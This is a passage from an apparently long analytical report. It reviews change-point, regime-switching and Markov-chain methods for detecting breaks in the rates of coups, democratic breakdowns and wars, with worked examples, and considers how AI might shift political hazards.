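Researchers of democratization often divide history at famous dates such as 1974 or 1989. Hermansen and colleagues wanted to estimate the dates of breaks and show how uncertain those estimates are. For each candidate year, they calculate how much worse a break in that year fits the data than a break in the best-fitting year. They then simulate many datasets with a break in the candidate year and record how often the shortfall in fit is smaller than in the actual data. The year stays in the 95 per cent confidence set if this happens less than 95 per cent of the time. In the example with ten invented countries and a break in 1950, the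 set runs from 1948 to 1953. The interval for the size of the change runs from about 0.04 to 0.07, and the true value is 0.05.

The procedure gives a best estimate of the year of change even if nothing changed. Hermansen and colleagues therefore look for two warning signs: a confidence set that covers most of the period, and an interval for the size of the change that includes zero. They also plot how far the data deviate from a model with constant parameters.

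Both warning signs appeared when Hermansen, Knutsen and Nygård tested a proposed break in democratic survival. The political scientist Michael Albertus had argued that farming that depends on cheap labour endangered democracies mainly before the third wave of democratization began in 1974, and had found the effect only in the earlier part of the data. They let the date of the break vary between 1968 and 1980. Their best estimate was 1972, but they could not rule out any year in the range. They estimated the change at −1.1, with an interval from about −3.5 to +1.5.

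They do not conclude that Albertus was wrong. The data had many gaps, breakdowns are rare, and a measure that only separates democracies from autocracies records few changes. A plausible historical break with decades of observations on either side was too weak to confirm, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find the effect of AI in the same kind of data.

Hermansen and colleagues had more success with the link between income and democracy. This time they used V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which registers small changes every year, for countries around the world from 1789 to 2015. Their model compares each country with itself over time and allows for a worldwide trend. The only year in the 95 per cent confidence set was 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell. From then on, higher income was associated with slightly more democracy than before, perhaps because the Soviet Union no longer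 kept richer countries in its bloc autocratic. Multiplying a country's income by 2.7 raised its predicted score for the next year by only 0.001 more than it had before the break, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also warn that democracy may affect income, so the break could be in the correlation between the two and not in income's effect on democracy.

The worldwide estimate is small partly because regions changed at different times. In Eastern Europe and the Soviet area, the break again came in 1989 and was about eleven times as large as the global one. In Western Europe and North America, the break came in 1944. In the Middle East and North Africa, the confidence set covered every year the researchers considered, and the estimated change was close to zero. When Hermansen and colleagues fitted the model to one country at a time, the estimated dates ran from before 1850 in Switzerland to around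 2000 in Taiwan and Oman.

*Heterogeneous structural breaks in panel data models* (2018) gives further evidence that breaks differ between countries. Its method groups countries by patterns in the data rather than by region, and estimates breaks separately for each group. With four groups, the relation between income and democracy shifted in three and stayed constant in the fourth.

Pooling countries whose rates changed at different times can produce a break date on which nothing happened. Hermansen and colleagues simulated two countries with the same improvement in democracy, one in 1934 and the other in 1969. A model with a single break dated the change to 1957, with a confidence set that covered almost every year from 1935 to 1975. If AI changes political hazards in some countries a decade before others, a worldwide model could have the same problem. Fitting each country separately would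 avoid it for a yearly democracy score, but would hardly work for breakdowns, because most countries have had too few of them.

Researchers who agree on the date of a break may disagree about what changed. Amano and Nakajima, in *Estimating Waves of Temporal Heterogeneity*, fitted a change-point model to a yes-or-no measure of democracy and put the break in 1991, close to the earlier estimate. In their data, the effect of income on autocracies' chances of becoming democracies lost statistical significance after the break, whereas Hermansen, Knutsen and Nygård had found a stronger link. However, Hermansen, Knutsen and Nygård studied rises in a country's democracy score rather than transitions from autocracy. The safest reading is that something changed around the end of the Cold War and that the direction of the change depends on how one measures democracy.

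The effect of income on existing democracies is more relevant to forecasts of breakdown. Amano and Nakajima found that this effect had weakened gradually over the long run but stayed positive and significant. Their finding supports Kaufman's caution about relying on wealth to protect rich democracies, and suggests that the effect can change without a sudden break.

### When the change is gradual

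A change-point model assigns even a gradual change to a single date. Hermansen and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating democracy scores that rose in a straight line from 0.3 to 0.4 over either 8 or 16 years, with 100 datasets for each length. The confidence sets were wider than for a sudden change, and widest for the 16-year rise. The sets still tended to fall around the period of change, and the researchers consider the method useful for short transitions.

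Amano and Nakajima tested a slower transition and got less favourable results. They simulated 50 periods in which the effect of a variable fell from 10 to 0 over the middle 30. The change-point model estimated a fall of only 5.9, because it averaged part of the transition into the effect on each side of the break. It also estimated a significant effect of 1.8 for the last ten periods, when the true effect was zero, and extending the data to 100 periods did not remove the error. The two sets of simulations are compatible, because a transition that takes 8 or 16 years of a century is closer to a step than one that takes up most of the data.

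The alternative that Amano and Nakajima propose is a time-varying parameter model, in which the effect can move a little every year:

β<sub>t+1</sub> = β<sub>t</sub> + *v*<sub>t</sub>,

where *v*<sub>t</sub> is a random step. It estimated the gradual fall at 10.5, close to the true 10. The flexibility has a price, because an effect that can move every year may follow random noise. When the simulated change was sudden, the change-point model was more accurate. In real data on transitions to democracy, which make up only 2.3 per cent of the observations, the time-varying estimates fluctuated so wildly that the authors had to use a tighter prior to smooth them.

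In the earlier example of slow drift, the hazard starts at 1 per cent and grows by 5 per cent a year, reaching about 2.8 per cent by the 22nd year. A change-point model that splits this period in half will estimate a rise from 1.3 to 2.2 per cent. A forecaster who carries the 2.2 per cent forward understates the current risk and misses that it is still growing.

### Breaks near the end of the data

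The most important break for a forecast is usually a recent one, and recent breaks are the hardest to find. The worked series shows the problem. Had the researcher looked at the end of year 6, with a single high count to go on, the likelihood ratio for a break after year 5 would have been only 3. It would have reached 17 at the end of year 7, 35 after year 9 and 106 after year 10. The rate had doubled by year 6, but for the first year or so the data could not distinguish that from an ordinary bad year. (The delay becomes much longer when events are rare, as a later section explains.)

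Researchers therefore tend to exclude the ends of a series from the search. Hermansen, Knutsen and Nygård did not look for a break in the income–democracy relation after 2002, although their data ran to 2015. Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15 per cent of the series. In a series of yearly counts from 1950 to 2026, that rule would exclude any break after about 2015. The whole period of modern AI chatbots would fall outside the search, so a finding of "no break" would not be evidence about AI's effect.

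Andrews also developed a separate test for a break at the end of a series. It compares how badly a constant model fits the last few observations with how badly it fits every earlier stretch of the same length. If the fit is unusually bad for the recent stretch, the model may have stopped working. Hansen applied the test to the last three years of the American growth data, for forecasts from one to eight quarters ahead. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, and Hansen concluded that there was no sign of a break. The test can show that recent years are unusual, but three years of data cannot settle whether the change will last.

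The date of a break is also less certain than many published intervals suggest. Hansen's best estimate for a break in American growth was the last quarter of 1980. A common method gave a 90 per cent interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed for small and moderate breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, the end of the data, which excluded the best estimate. For a much clearer break, a fall of about two-thirds in the variance of growth after 1983, the intervals were half a year and 13 years long, respectively. Hansen was unsure whether the second method is too cautious, but its intervals show how hard it is to date a weak break.

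### A change-point in a democracy's age

The breaks discussed so far each happen in a particular calendar year. In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014, printed 2015), Svolik instead looked for a break at a particular age of a democracy. He defined a democracy as consolidated if its risk of breakdown falls sharply and durably at some point after its founding. He again inferred consolidation from when democracies failed, but this time separately for military coups and incumbent takeovers.

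In *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), a summary of the article, Svolik counts 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55 and incumbent takeovers caused 27, while six happened during civil wars and two during popular uprisings. The risk of a coup falls from 1 in 33 a year in a new democracy to 1 in 200 after about two decades. At those rates, coups would end 46 per cent of new democracies within 20 years and about 10 per cent of the survivors in the next 20. Svolik found no such decline for incumbent takeovers.

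Coups and takeovers are both more common in poorer countries with stagnating economies, but their other causes differ. Coups are most likely in former military dictatorships, and they were the main cause of democratic breakdown during the Cold War. Takeovers tend to happen in new democracies that are rich in natural resources or have a presidential constitution.

The difference between coups and takeovers is important, but the result for takeovers is less certain. The data include only half as many takeovers as coups, so a moderate decline with age would have been harder to detect. And the coup rate may fall with age only because the fragile democracies failed first, as in the earlier mixture example.

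The aging of democracies can also look like a break at a calendar date. Many countries became democracies around 1990. If Svolik's estimates apply to them, their yearly risk of a coup fell from about 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent around 2010. A researcher who counted coups by year without recording each democracy's age might attribute that fall to an event around that time. A study of the AI period would need to include both the calendar year and the age of each democracy.

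Svolik's results also affect how to read the unbroken record of democracies at least 50 years old. If incumbent takeovers do not become less likely with age, something other than age, such as wealth, must have protected these democracies from them. Decades without a breakdown are then better evidence about an old democracy's risk of a coup than about its risk of an incumbent takeover, which is the danger Davidson expects AI to increase first.

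## Whether earlier suspected breaks in war and coup rates were real

The best-studied dispute over a break in political violence concerns war. Two world wars killed tens of millions of people between 1914 and 1945, and no war between states has come close since. Some scholars call the decades after 1945 the long peace and think war changed permanently. Others think the world has been lucky. Wars differ from coups and democratic breakdowns, but all three are rare, and war records go back two centuries. Researchers looking for an effect of AI on coups will have a much shorter period to study.

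### Clauset's test of the long peace

Aaron Clauset examined whether suspected breaks in war rates were real in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He used the Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. He started from a stationary model that Lewis Fry Richardson had proposed in the 1940s, in which wars begin at a constant rate and their sizes all come from one unchanging distribution.

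That distribution has a very heavy tail. Above about 7,000 deaths, the probability of a war of size *x* is roughly proportional to *x*<sup>−1.53</sup>, so raising a size threshold tenfold leaves about 30 per cent as many wars above it. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) traces this variation to escalation. From one year to the next, most conflicts are about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. With this much variation, a long run of small wars can happen by chance.

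*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) simulates many alternative histories of the 95 recorded wars. Each keeps the dates on which the wars began but gives every war a size drawn at random, with replacement, from the 95 recorded sizes. In the real record, 19 large wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths) began between 1823 and 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. Yet 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003. About 11 per cent contained a period as violent as 1914–1939, when ten large wars began.

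He then asked how long the peace would have to last to become statistically significant. He extended the artificial histories into the future at the historical rate, and supposed that the real world would continue to have one large war every 12.8 years. The real count would fall below 95 per cent of the artificial ones after about a century. The 2018 paper puts the wait at 100 to 140 years. With no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ruled out that scenario.

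### Why a failed test does not show stability

The 62 per cent figure is the chance of finding such a peaceful period somewhere in 180 years, which is separate from whether wars after 1939 were less likely to become large than earlier ones. About 39 of the 95 wars began after 1939, and five of them (13 per cent) were large, compared with 19 of the earlier 56 (34 per cent). The data are about 18 times as probable with a change at that date as without one, by the likelihood-ratio method used for the worked series.

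The test statistic of 5.8 is above the threshold of 3.84 for a date named in advance, but below Andrews's threshold of 8.68 for a date found by searching. The end of the Second World War falls between these two cases, because it is an obvious date to test but scholars proposed it after they had seen the peace that followed. The evidence for a change is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the raw difference between 34 and 13 per cent implies.

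A test can also miss a real change. Suppose the rate of large wars halved in 1940, from one every 6.2 years to one every 12.4. If the rate had not changed, a researcher would expect about ten large wars in the next 64 years, and would need to see four or fewer to reject a constant rate at the 5 per cent level. At the halved rate, the chance of seeing four or fewer is only 41 per cent, so even a researcher who knew the old rate exactly would miss the change more often than not.

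Clauset accepts that the test has little power with only 95 wars. He does not rule out a change, but concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic. However, the record is compatible with a halving of the risk of large wars, and a forecaster who ignored a change of that size would be badly wrong.

### Analyses that find a break

The statistician Nils Lid Hjort used the same 95 wars as Clauset and reached a partly different conclusion. In a blog post for the University of Oslo, he took the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths and let the heaviness of the tail of the size distribution change at an unknown date. The best-fitting date was February 1965, which the dataset treats as the start of the second phase of the Vietnam War. Wars ten times as large were about 35 per cent as common before that date and about 12 per cent as common after it.

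Hjort gives a p-value of 0.007 for the difference, but the calculation treats 1965 as chosen in advance. His figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 10 and a test statistic of 4.7, well below Andrews's threshold for a break date found by searching the data. Hjort's general test for instability also did not reject a constant tail, and a version designed to detect this kind of change gave a p-value of 0.06.

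Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, made a stronger case by modelling the sizes of all 95 wars and allowing for uncertainty about the date of the break. Their best estimate was 1950, when the Korean War began. After the break, the median war was smaller and the tail was lighter. In an interview with Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, Nygård said that wars after Korea had killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. Cunen said the statisticians could already conclude that the world had become more peaceful. They disagree with Clauset partly about what to measure. In their model, a fall in the size of a typical war counts as evidence of a break, but it is only weak evidence about the risk of another world war.

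The date is still uncertain. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, list 1939 and 1965 as other likely candidates. They also considered how often the word "anti-war" appears in millions of digitised books. The word count alone pointed to 1962. Adding it to the battle-death data moved the estimate from 1950 to 1965, even when it had only a fifth of the weight.

Word counts are available every year, which makes them an appealing supplement to data on rare events such as large wars. To combine the two series, Cunen and Hjort had to assume that both changed at the same time for the same reason. They also discarded the word counts before 1914, because the first appearance of "anti-war" was not the change they were looking for. They warn that, at worst, combining sources in this way contaminates good data with irrelevant noise.

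In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) allowed any number of breaks and included civil, colonial and other wars. Their algorithm divides the series into segments, measures how well a single distribution fits each one, and adds a penalty for every extra break. They first tested the standard methods on artificial heavy-tailed data with 600 observations and one change in the middle. Most methods failed to find exactly one break. Even with the best method, only about a third of the reported breaks were within eight observations of the true one. Fagan and colleagues were therefore highly confident in a break only if it appeared under two different penalties.

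In the Correlates of War data, the method found breaks just before the First World War and just after the Second under both penalties. The violent period between about 1910 and 1950 may therefore have been the unusual one. If so, the change after 1950 was the end of a temporary danger, and a model with one lasting break would describe it badly. The method found no breaks in wars between non-state groups, so it does not find them everywhere.

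The most recent analysis deliberately uses historical knowledge. Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, add a surcharge to the penalty for a break in year *t*:

*A* × [1 − exp(−(*t* − 1914)²/2σ²)] × [1 − exp(−(*t* − 1939)²/2σ²)],

where *A* is the maximum surcharge and σ, which they set to 10, controls how quickly it rises with distance from the start of each world war. A break in 1913 costs less than 1 per cent of the maximum and one in 1946 about 22 per cent, while a break in 1994 costs all of it. The algorithm found breaks in 1913 and 1946. Without the surcharge, it had also found several others.

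This result does not independently confirm the earlier ones, because Jacobs and Chen chose 1914 and 1939 for the world wars, which also dominate the battle deaths. The method also gives no uncertainty intervals. In its favour, the penalty does not force breaks onto the supplied dates. When Jacobs and Chen supplied four events that might have affected oil prices, every break the method found was about six months or more from the nearest event. Anyone who uses such a method with the release date of ChatGPT should also report the result without that date.

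| Analysis | What could change | Breaks allowed | Most likely dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Number of wars with at least 26,625 deaths | One, after the Second World War | No significant change |
| Hjort's University of Oslo post | Tail of the 51 largest wars between states | One | 1965 |
| Nygård and colleagues | Sizes of all 95 wars between states | One | 1950 |
| Cunen and Hjort | The same sizes and the use of "anti-war" | One, shared by both series | 1965 |
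| Fagan and colleagues, absolute deaths | Sizes of all types of war | Any number | About 1910 and 1950 |
| Fagan and colleagues, deaths per head | Sizes relative to world population | Any number | The same two, and less certainly 1883 and 1994 |
| Jacobs and Chen | Sizes of all types of war | Any number, cheapest near 1914 and 1939 | 1913 and 1946 |

Dividing deaths by world population makes a decline easier to find. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that this adjustment would nearly always produce an apparent decline. The adjustment also assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. It does make sense for estimating an average person's chance of dying in battle. Raw and per-capita deaths are both valid measures, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same wars.

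Small changes in the proposed break date can matter just as much. Another dataset, which Fagan and colleagues also used, lists 574 wars of all types between 1816 and 2007. About 63 per cent of them began by 1945, including six of the eight deadliest relative to world population. If a war's size had nothing to do with its date, the chance that at least six of the eight would begin by 1945 would be about 38 per cent. The other two, the last phase of the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War, began between 1946 and 1950. Moving the break to 1950 puts all eight before it, which would happen by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. An analyst who tried both dates and reported only the second would greatly overstate the evidence for a break.

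The analyses that find breaks all concern the sizes of wars. Clauset also tested the intervals between wars and found them consistent with a constant rate, so wars may have become smaller without becoming rarer. Coup researchers likewise need separate tests for the rate of attempts, their chance of success and what happens afterwards.

### The decline in coups

Coups were most common in the 1960s and 1970s. Sub-Saharan Africa had five in the first two months of 1966. Powell and Thyne checked alleged coup attempts from 1950 to 2010 and accepted about 450, or more than seven a year. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts about 29 coups and attempts after 2010, or four or five a year.

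The hazard of a coup attempt per country fell further than the annual number of attempts, because many new states became independent over the same period. If there were on average about 145 countries a year before 2010 and about 195 afterwards, the hazard fell from roughly 5 attempts per 100 country-years to a little over 2.

The end of the Cold War is a plausible date for a break. *Electoral Reversals*, a paper on why some coups lead to elections, describes a pronounced decline in unconstitutional seizures of power since the early 1990s and attributes it to international pressure. The countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold competitive elections after a coup. If this is right, the end of the Cold War changed two parameters by lowering the rate of coups and raising the probability of a return to elections after one.

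But the average hazard could have fallen even without a break, because democracies were also getting older and many coup-prone countries were growing richer. To show that the end of the Cold War mattered, a researcher would have to find that countries of the same age and income had fewer coups after it than before.

### The coups since 2020

The decline seemed to reverse in 2021. Inkstick Media (2022) counts successful coups in Chad, Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso and Myanmar, and failed attempts in Niger, Sudan and Guinea-Bissau, between February 2021 and February 2022. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, warned of an epidemic of coups.

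Africa had one successful coup in 2020 (in Mali), four in 2021, two in 2022 (both in Burkina Faso), two in 2023 (Niger and Gabon), none in 2024 and two in 2025 (Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau). Soldiers in Benin attempted a coup in December 2025 but failed, and the latest addition to Powell and Thyne's dataset is the attempt in Niger in August 2026.

Naunihal Singh rejects the idea of an epidemic of coups in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022). He attributes the cluster to coincidence among countries already prone to coups. These countries had recent successful coups, low economic development, and regimes that were neither very democratic nor very authoritarian. He finds no sign that growing insurgencies or Western military training were responsible.

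Chance can produce clusters of coup attempts more often than it might seem. If attempts happen independently at a worldwide rate of 4.5 a year, the probability of nine or more in any particular twelve months is about 4 per cent. But commentators noticed these twelve months because so many attempts fell within them, so the relevant probability is that of at least one twelve-month period in a decade containing nine or more, which is about 60 per cent.

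The cluster is harder to dismiss as chance within Africa, where eight of the nine attempts took place. Sub-Saharan Africa had 23 attempts between 2000 and 2010, or about two a year. At that rate, a twelve-month period with eight or more attempts would occur in only about 6 per cent of decades. That figure is still too low, because commentators chose both the continent and the year after seeing where and when the coups had happened.

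Contagion is one possible cause of such clusters. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are coups really contagious?*, point out that earlier studies could not distinguish contagion from the geographic clustering of coup-prone countries or from shocks that affect several countries at once. They used extreme bounds analysis, which re-estimates an effect with many combinations of control variables to see whether it persists. They found that coups do not spread from country to country, whereas events involving mass participation, such as protests, often do.

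This supports Singh on contagion, although the study predates the recent cluster of coups. It does not show whether there has been a structural break, because a common shock that permanently raised the coup hazard in many countries would be a break even if no coup inspired another.

Singh argues that norms against coups have eroded since the Cold War and will probably get weaker. He expects coup rates to return neither to their Cold War highs nor to the lows that followed. The second prediction implies that the hazard has risen, and so that there was a break. His disagreement with people who see a new era of coups is mainly about what caused the rise and how bad it will be.

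No one appears to have published a change-point test of the cluster. One way to test Singh's argument would be to repeat Treisman's exercise for coups, using Singh's three risk factors and data up to 2019 to predict the number of coups from 2020 to 2026. Many more coups than predicted would be evidence of a break.

The answer matters for research on AI because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than two years after the cluster began. Anyone who tests for a break in coups at that date could pick up the earlier rise, which Singh explains without reference to AI, and mistake it for an effect of AI.

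### Civil wars and earlier technologies

The evidence on civil wars points towards stability. A change-point analysis of civil war outbreaks in 156 countries between 1945 and 1999, a period that included decolonisation and the end of the Cold War, found no break in the effects of income and population. The analysis tested only those two effects, so the overall hazard could still have changed for other reasons. Civil wars are also so rare that a moderate change in either effect would be hard to detect.

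No quantitative study appears to have estimated how an earlier technology, such as the telegraph, radio or television, changed the hazard of coups or democratic breakdown. The closest evidence is on wars. Clauset finds it mysterious that their frequency and sizes look so stable even though population, communications, technology and methods of fighting changed enormously.

Clauset suggests two ways the apparent stability could be misleading. Technologies and institutions that made war less likely may have offset others that made it more likely. Or wars may have become rarer in Europe and more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, leaving the world total about the same.

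A technology that reached countries at different times would make a better test. If the coup hazard changed in each country soon after it acquired national radio, for example, a researcher could separate the effect of radio from that of the Cold War or any other event that affected every country at once.

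## Models in which risk moves between hidden states

If the violent decades between about 1910 and 1950 were a temporary danger, a change-point model needs two unrelated breaks to describe them, whereas a regime-switching model treats them as one period in a high-risk state that the world could enter again. The standard version comes from Hamilton's *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989), which let the average growth rate of the American economy jump between values at dates the model had to infer. In the estimates, growth switched repeatedly between positive and negative, and Hamilton suggested using these switches to define recessions.

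In a model of coups, the hidden states are low and high risk, called hazard states, rather than economic expansion and recession. The researcher infers the current state from the number of coups.

### One step of the filter

Suppose the world averages 5 coups a year in the low state and 10 in the high state. The states follow a Markov chain, so the chance of moving between them depends only on the current state. A transition matrix lists these chances, which are invented for this example.

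| State this year | Low next year | High next year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With these numbers, a low spell lasts 20 years on average (1/0.05) and a high spell lasts five (1/0.20). The world is in the high state 20 per cent of the time (0.05/(0.05 + 0.20)).

Hamilton's filter has two steps, prediction and updating. Say the analyst thinks there is a 0.10 chance that last year was in the high state. The predicted chance for this year is

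0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125.

Nine coups then occur. The Poisson formula gives nine coups a probability of 0.125 in the high state (the same figure by coincidence) and 0.036 in the low state. By Bayes' rule, the updated chance of the high state is

(0.125 × 0.125) / (0.125 × 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.036) ≈ 0.33.

That figure is the starting point for the next year's estimate. A second year with nine coups would raise the probability of being in the high state to 0.59, and a third such year would raise it to 0.77. A second year with only four coups would lower it to 0.04. Later data also change the estimates for earlier years. After a second year with nine coups, the probability that the first year was already in the high state rises from 0.33 to 0.57.

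The analyst also has to estimate the two rates and the transition matrix. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability of this year's count given all the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities over every year gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the rates and transition probabilities that maximize it.

Hamilton's later survey, *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (2016), compared the model's results with the official American recession dates. In official expansions, output grew at an average of 4.5 per cent a year, and 95 per cent of quarters were followed by another quarter of expansion. The model produced very similar figures from output alone. But the economy had gone in and out of recession many times, so the data contained several examples of each state.

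### Hidden states in political data

In *Phase Transitions of Civil Unrest across Countries and Time*, Braha (2023) fitted a model of this kind to yearly records of strikes, riots, purges, revolutions and other unrest in 170 countries from 1946 to 2017. For 81 of the countries, the chosen model had two hidden states, one with low unrest and one with high unrest. Braha compares the states to climate and individual outbreaks to weather, since a country can have a riot during a calm period or a quiet year during a turbulent one.

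The number of states is less certain than it looks. A two-state model has eight parameters, and each country has at most 72 yearly observations. Braha chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. Hamilton warns that the usual theory behind this criterion does not hold for switching models, because if there is only one state, the probability of moving between two has no true value for the estimate to approach. Braha's simulations tested whether the chosen model could have produced the data, but not whether a one-state model would have done as well.

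Coups are harder still, because most countries have none in most years. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) recommends a simpler approach for sparse data. Researchers define the states themselves, from their knowledge of the subject, and fit a separate forecast for each. For AI, they would have to decide in advance what counts as a dangerous state.

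### Change-points as a special case

A change-point model is a switching model in which the process can never return to a state it has left. Chib used this link to estimate several breaks at once in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (1998). In the coup example, lowering the chance of moving from high risk to low risk from 0.20 to 0 makes a temporary period of high risk permanent, which is a structural break. With several breaks, the process moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3, each with its own rate. A general switching model with four states has twelve transition probabilities to estimate, while Chib's version has three. The analyst still has to fix the number of states in advance, a limitation that *Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Multiple Change-point Model* (2015) tries to remove.

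The two versions can give similar estimates of the current state but different long-range forecasts. After the year with nine coups, the probability of being in the high state is 0.37 in the change-point version and 0.33 in the switching version. For ten years later, the switching version forecasts 6.0 coups a year, because by then its forecast has returned to the long-run average. The change-point version forecasts 8.1, because the world can still enter the high state but can never leave it.

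One year of data is barely enough to distinguish between the two transition matrices, so the forecast depends on a judgement about whether the change is reversible. The matrix that allows no return to low risk fits better if AI permanently removes a ruler's need for other people's cooperation, but a return is possible if institutions can learn to restrain rulers who have obedient machines.

### Letting AI change the chance of switching

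The transition probabilities do not have to be constant. Economists in the 1990s let them depend on a covariate, such as a leading indicator of recession. Filardo (1998), in *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities*, mentions an application to business cycles (Filardo's own) and one to exchange rates by Diebold, Lee and Weinbach. A common form for the chance of moving from low to high is

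*p*<sub>t</sub> = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bz*<sub>t−1</sub>))),

where *z*<sub>t−1</sub> is last year's value of the covariate and *b* is its effect. If *a* is −2.94 and *b* is 1, the chance is 5 per cent when *z* is 0, about 12.5 per cent when *z* is 1 and 28 per cent when *z* is 2.

A measure of AI could enter the model here. The share of military and police work that a country has automated would suit the danger of singular loyalty, and the gap between the strongest private systems and those available to everyone else would suit the danger of exclusive access. A general AI capability score would be easier to obtain, but it is the same for every country in a given year, so it could not explain why risk rose in one country and not another.

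*Bayesian hidden Markov models for latent variable labeling assignments in conflict research* (2021) models armed conflict as moving between hidden states of non-violence, stable violence and intensified violence. The transition rates depend on ceasefires, democracy, income and population. After a ceasefire, conflicts were more likely to leave stable violence, usually for non-violence but sometimes for intensified violence. A covariate can therefore make a situation less stable without determining the direction of change, and the same could be true of AI.

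Filardo found that the standard filter may not work if the covariate is still related to the current hidden state after accounting for the observed data. AI deployment could easily be such a covariate. A leader who already plans to stay in office illegally may buy automated surveillance as preparation, so the purchase would be partly a symptom of high risk. Using last year's deployment figure often solves the problem, but it does not help if the leader made the plan before both the purchase and the takeover. The analyst cannot directly check whether deployment is related to the state, because the state is hidden. The alternative is to model deployment and political risk together, which requires more data.

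Even with a suitable covariate, *b* would be very hard to estimate. *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Regime-Switching Models* (2020) shows that in a wide range of these models, the estimates approach the true values as the series gets longer. But extra decades of data help only if the covariate varies, and the automation of armies and ministries was close to zero for almost the whole history of coups.

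### Political regimes as Markov chains

Political scientists also use Markov chains to study political regimes, or types of government such as democracy and autocracy. Unlike hazard states, these regimes are observed. A researcher can look up whether a country was a democracy in 1985 but has to infer whether it was in a high-risk state. Two democracies with the same score on a democracy index may face very different hazards.

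Przeworski and his co-authors (2000) classified countries as either democracies or dictatorships and concluded that higher income helps democracies survive but does not make dictatorships more likely to become democratic. In *Democratic Transitions*, Epstein, Bates and colleagues (2006) found a mistake in the significance tests behind that conclusion. They also added a middle category, partial democracy, for countries with Polity scores from 1 to 7. Their data cover 169 countries from 1960 to 2000 and give the following yearly transition rates.

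| Previous year | Autocracy | Partial democracy | Full democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 97.3% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Partial democracy | 6.4% | 90.4% | 3.3% |
| Full democracy | 1.1% | 0.8% | 98.2% |

Epstein and colleagues sorted regimes into autocracies, partial democracies and full democracies. Partial democracies were by far the least stable, and 80 per cent of all transitions began or ended with one. With this three-way split, higher income both helped full democracies survive and made countries more likely to leave autocracy. The risk of leaving democracy declined smoothly as income rose, which is evidence against relying on an income threshold to protect rich democracies.

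The table can also be used to test the Markov assumption. Applying the yearly rates five times implies that 12 per cent of autocracies, 38 per cent of partial democracies and 9 per cent of full democracies would be in a different category after five years. The actual figures were about 11, almost 40 and 7 per cent. The assumption works well over five years, although autocracies and full democracies lasted slightly longer than it implies.

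Longer forecasts depend more heavily on the assumption that past transition rates will continue. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm 2022) treats each of the 21 Polity scores as a separate state and uses data from 1800 to 2018. Its model predicts that the share of autocracies will peak at 34 per cent in 2063 and that eventually about 46 per cent of countries will be full democracies at any one time, though individual countries will keep moving in and out of that group. *Political Institutions and Output Collapses* (Imam and Temple 2023) also concludes that liberal democracy is not an absorbing state, meaning one that a country never leaves once it enters. Its data on developing countries since 1971 imply that such countries will spend between half and two-thirds of their time as democracies. Both forecasts assume constant transition rates, but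 under the AI hypothesis those rates would change.

### Waiting times that depend on history

In a Markov chain, a country is as likely to leave its current state after fifty years as after one. Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*. They placed countries on a two-dimensional map built from V-Dem data for 1900 to 2021. One axis runs from autocracy to democracy, and the other reflects a trade-off between electoral capability and civil liberties. They then measured how long each country stayed in roughly the same position on the map.

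The waiting times had a heavy tail, with the probability of a wait longer than *t* years falling roughly as 1/*t*. On that pattern, 10 per cent of waits last more than 10 years, 5 per cent more than 20 and 1 per cent more than 100. If the chance of leaving were constant and the same 10 per cent lasted more than 10 years, only 1 per cent would last more than 20 and practically none more than 100. The heavy tail means that the yearly chance of change falls the longer a country has gone without changing, so a forecaster would need to know the country's history as well as its current political regime.

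Klimm's data seem to point the other way, since a statistical test of chains with memories of one to seven years favoured the shortest. But with 21 states, a two-year memory requires 8,820 free probabilities instead of 420, so the test heavily penalises any memory longer than one year. And because no chain's memory exceeded seven years, the test cannot distinguish ten years of stability from fifty.

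A heavy tail can also arise without individual countries having long memories. Suppose each country has its own constant hazard, and therefore no memory, and these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*. The share of waits longer than *t* is then 1/(1 + *mt*), which has the same 1/*t* tail. This is another version of the mixture of fragile and consolidated democracies. Uhlig and colleagues reproduced the movements of 108 countries between 1990 and 2020 with a simulation that treated them all alike. Differences between countries may therefore be unnecessary to explain the pattern, but the simulation does not rule them out. The study also counts any sizeable institutional change as the end of a wait, so its waits do not directly measure the time to a democratic breakdown.

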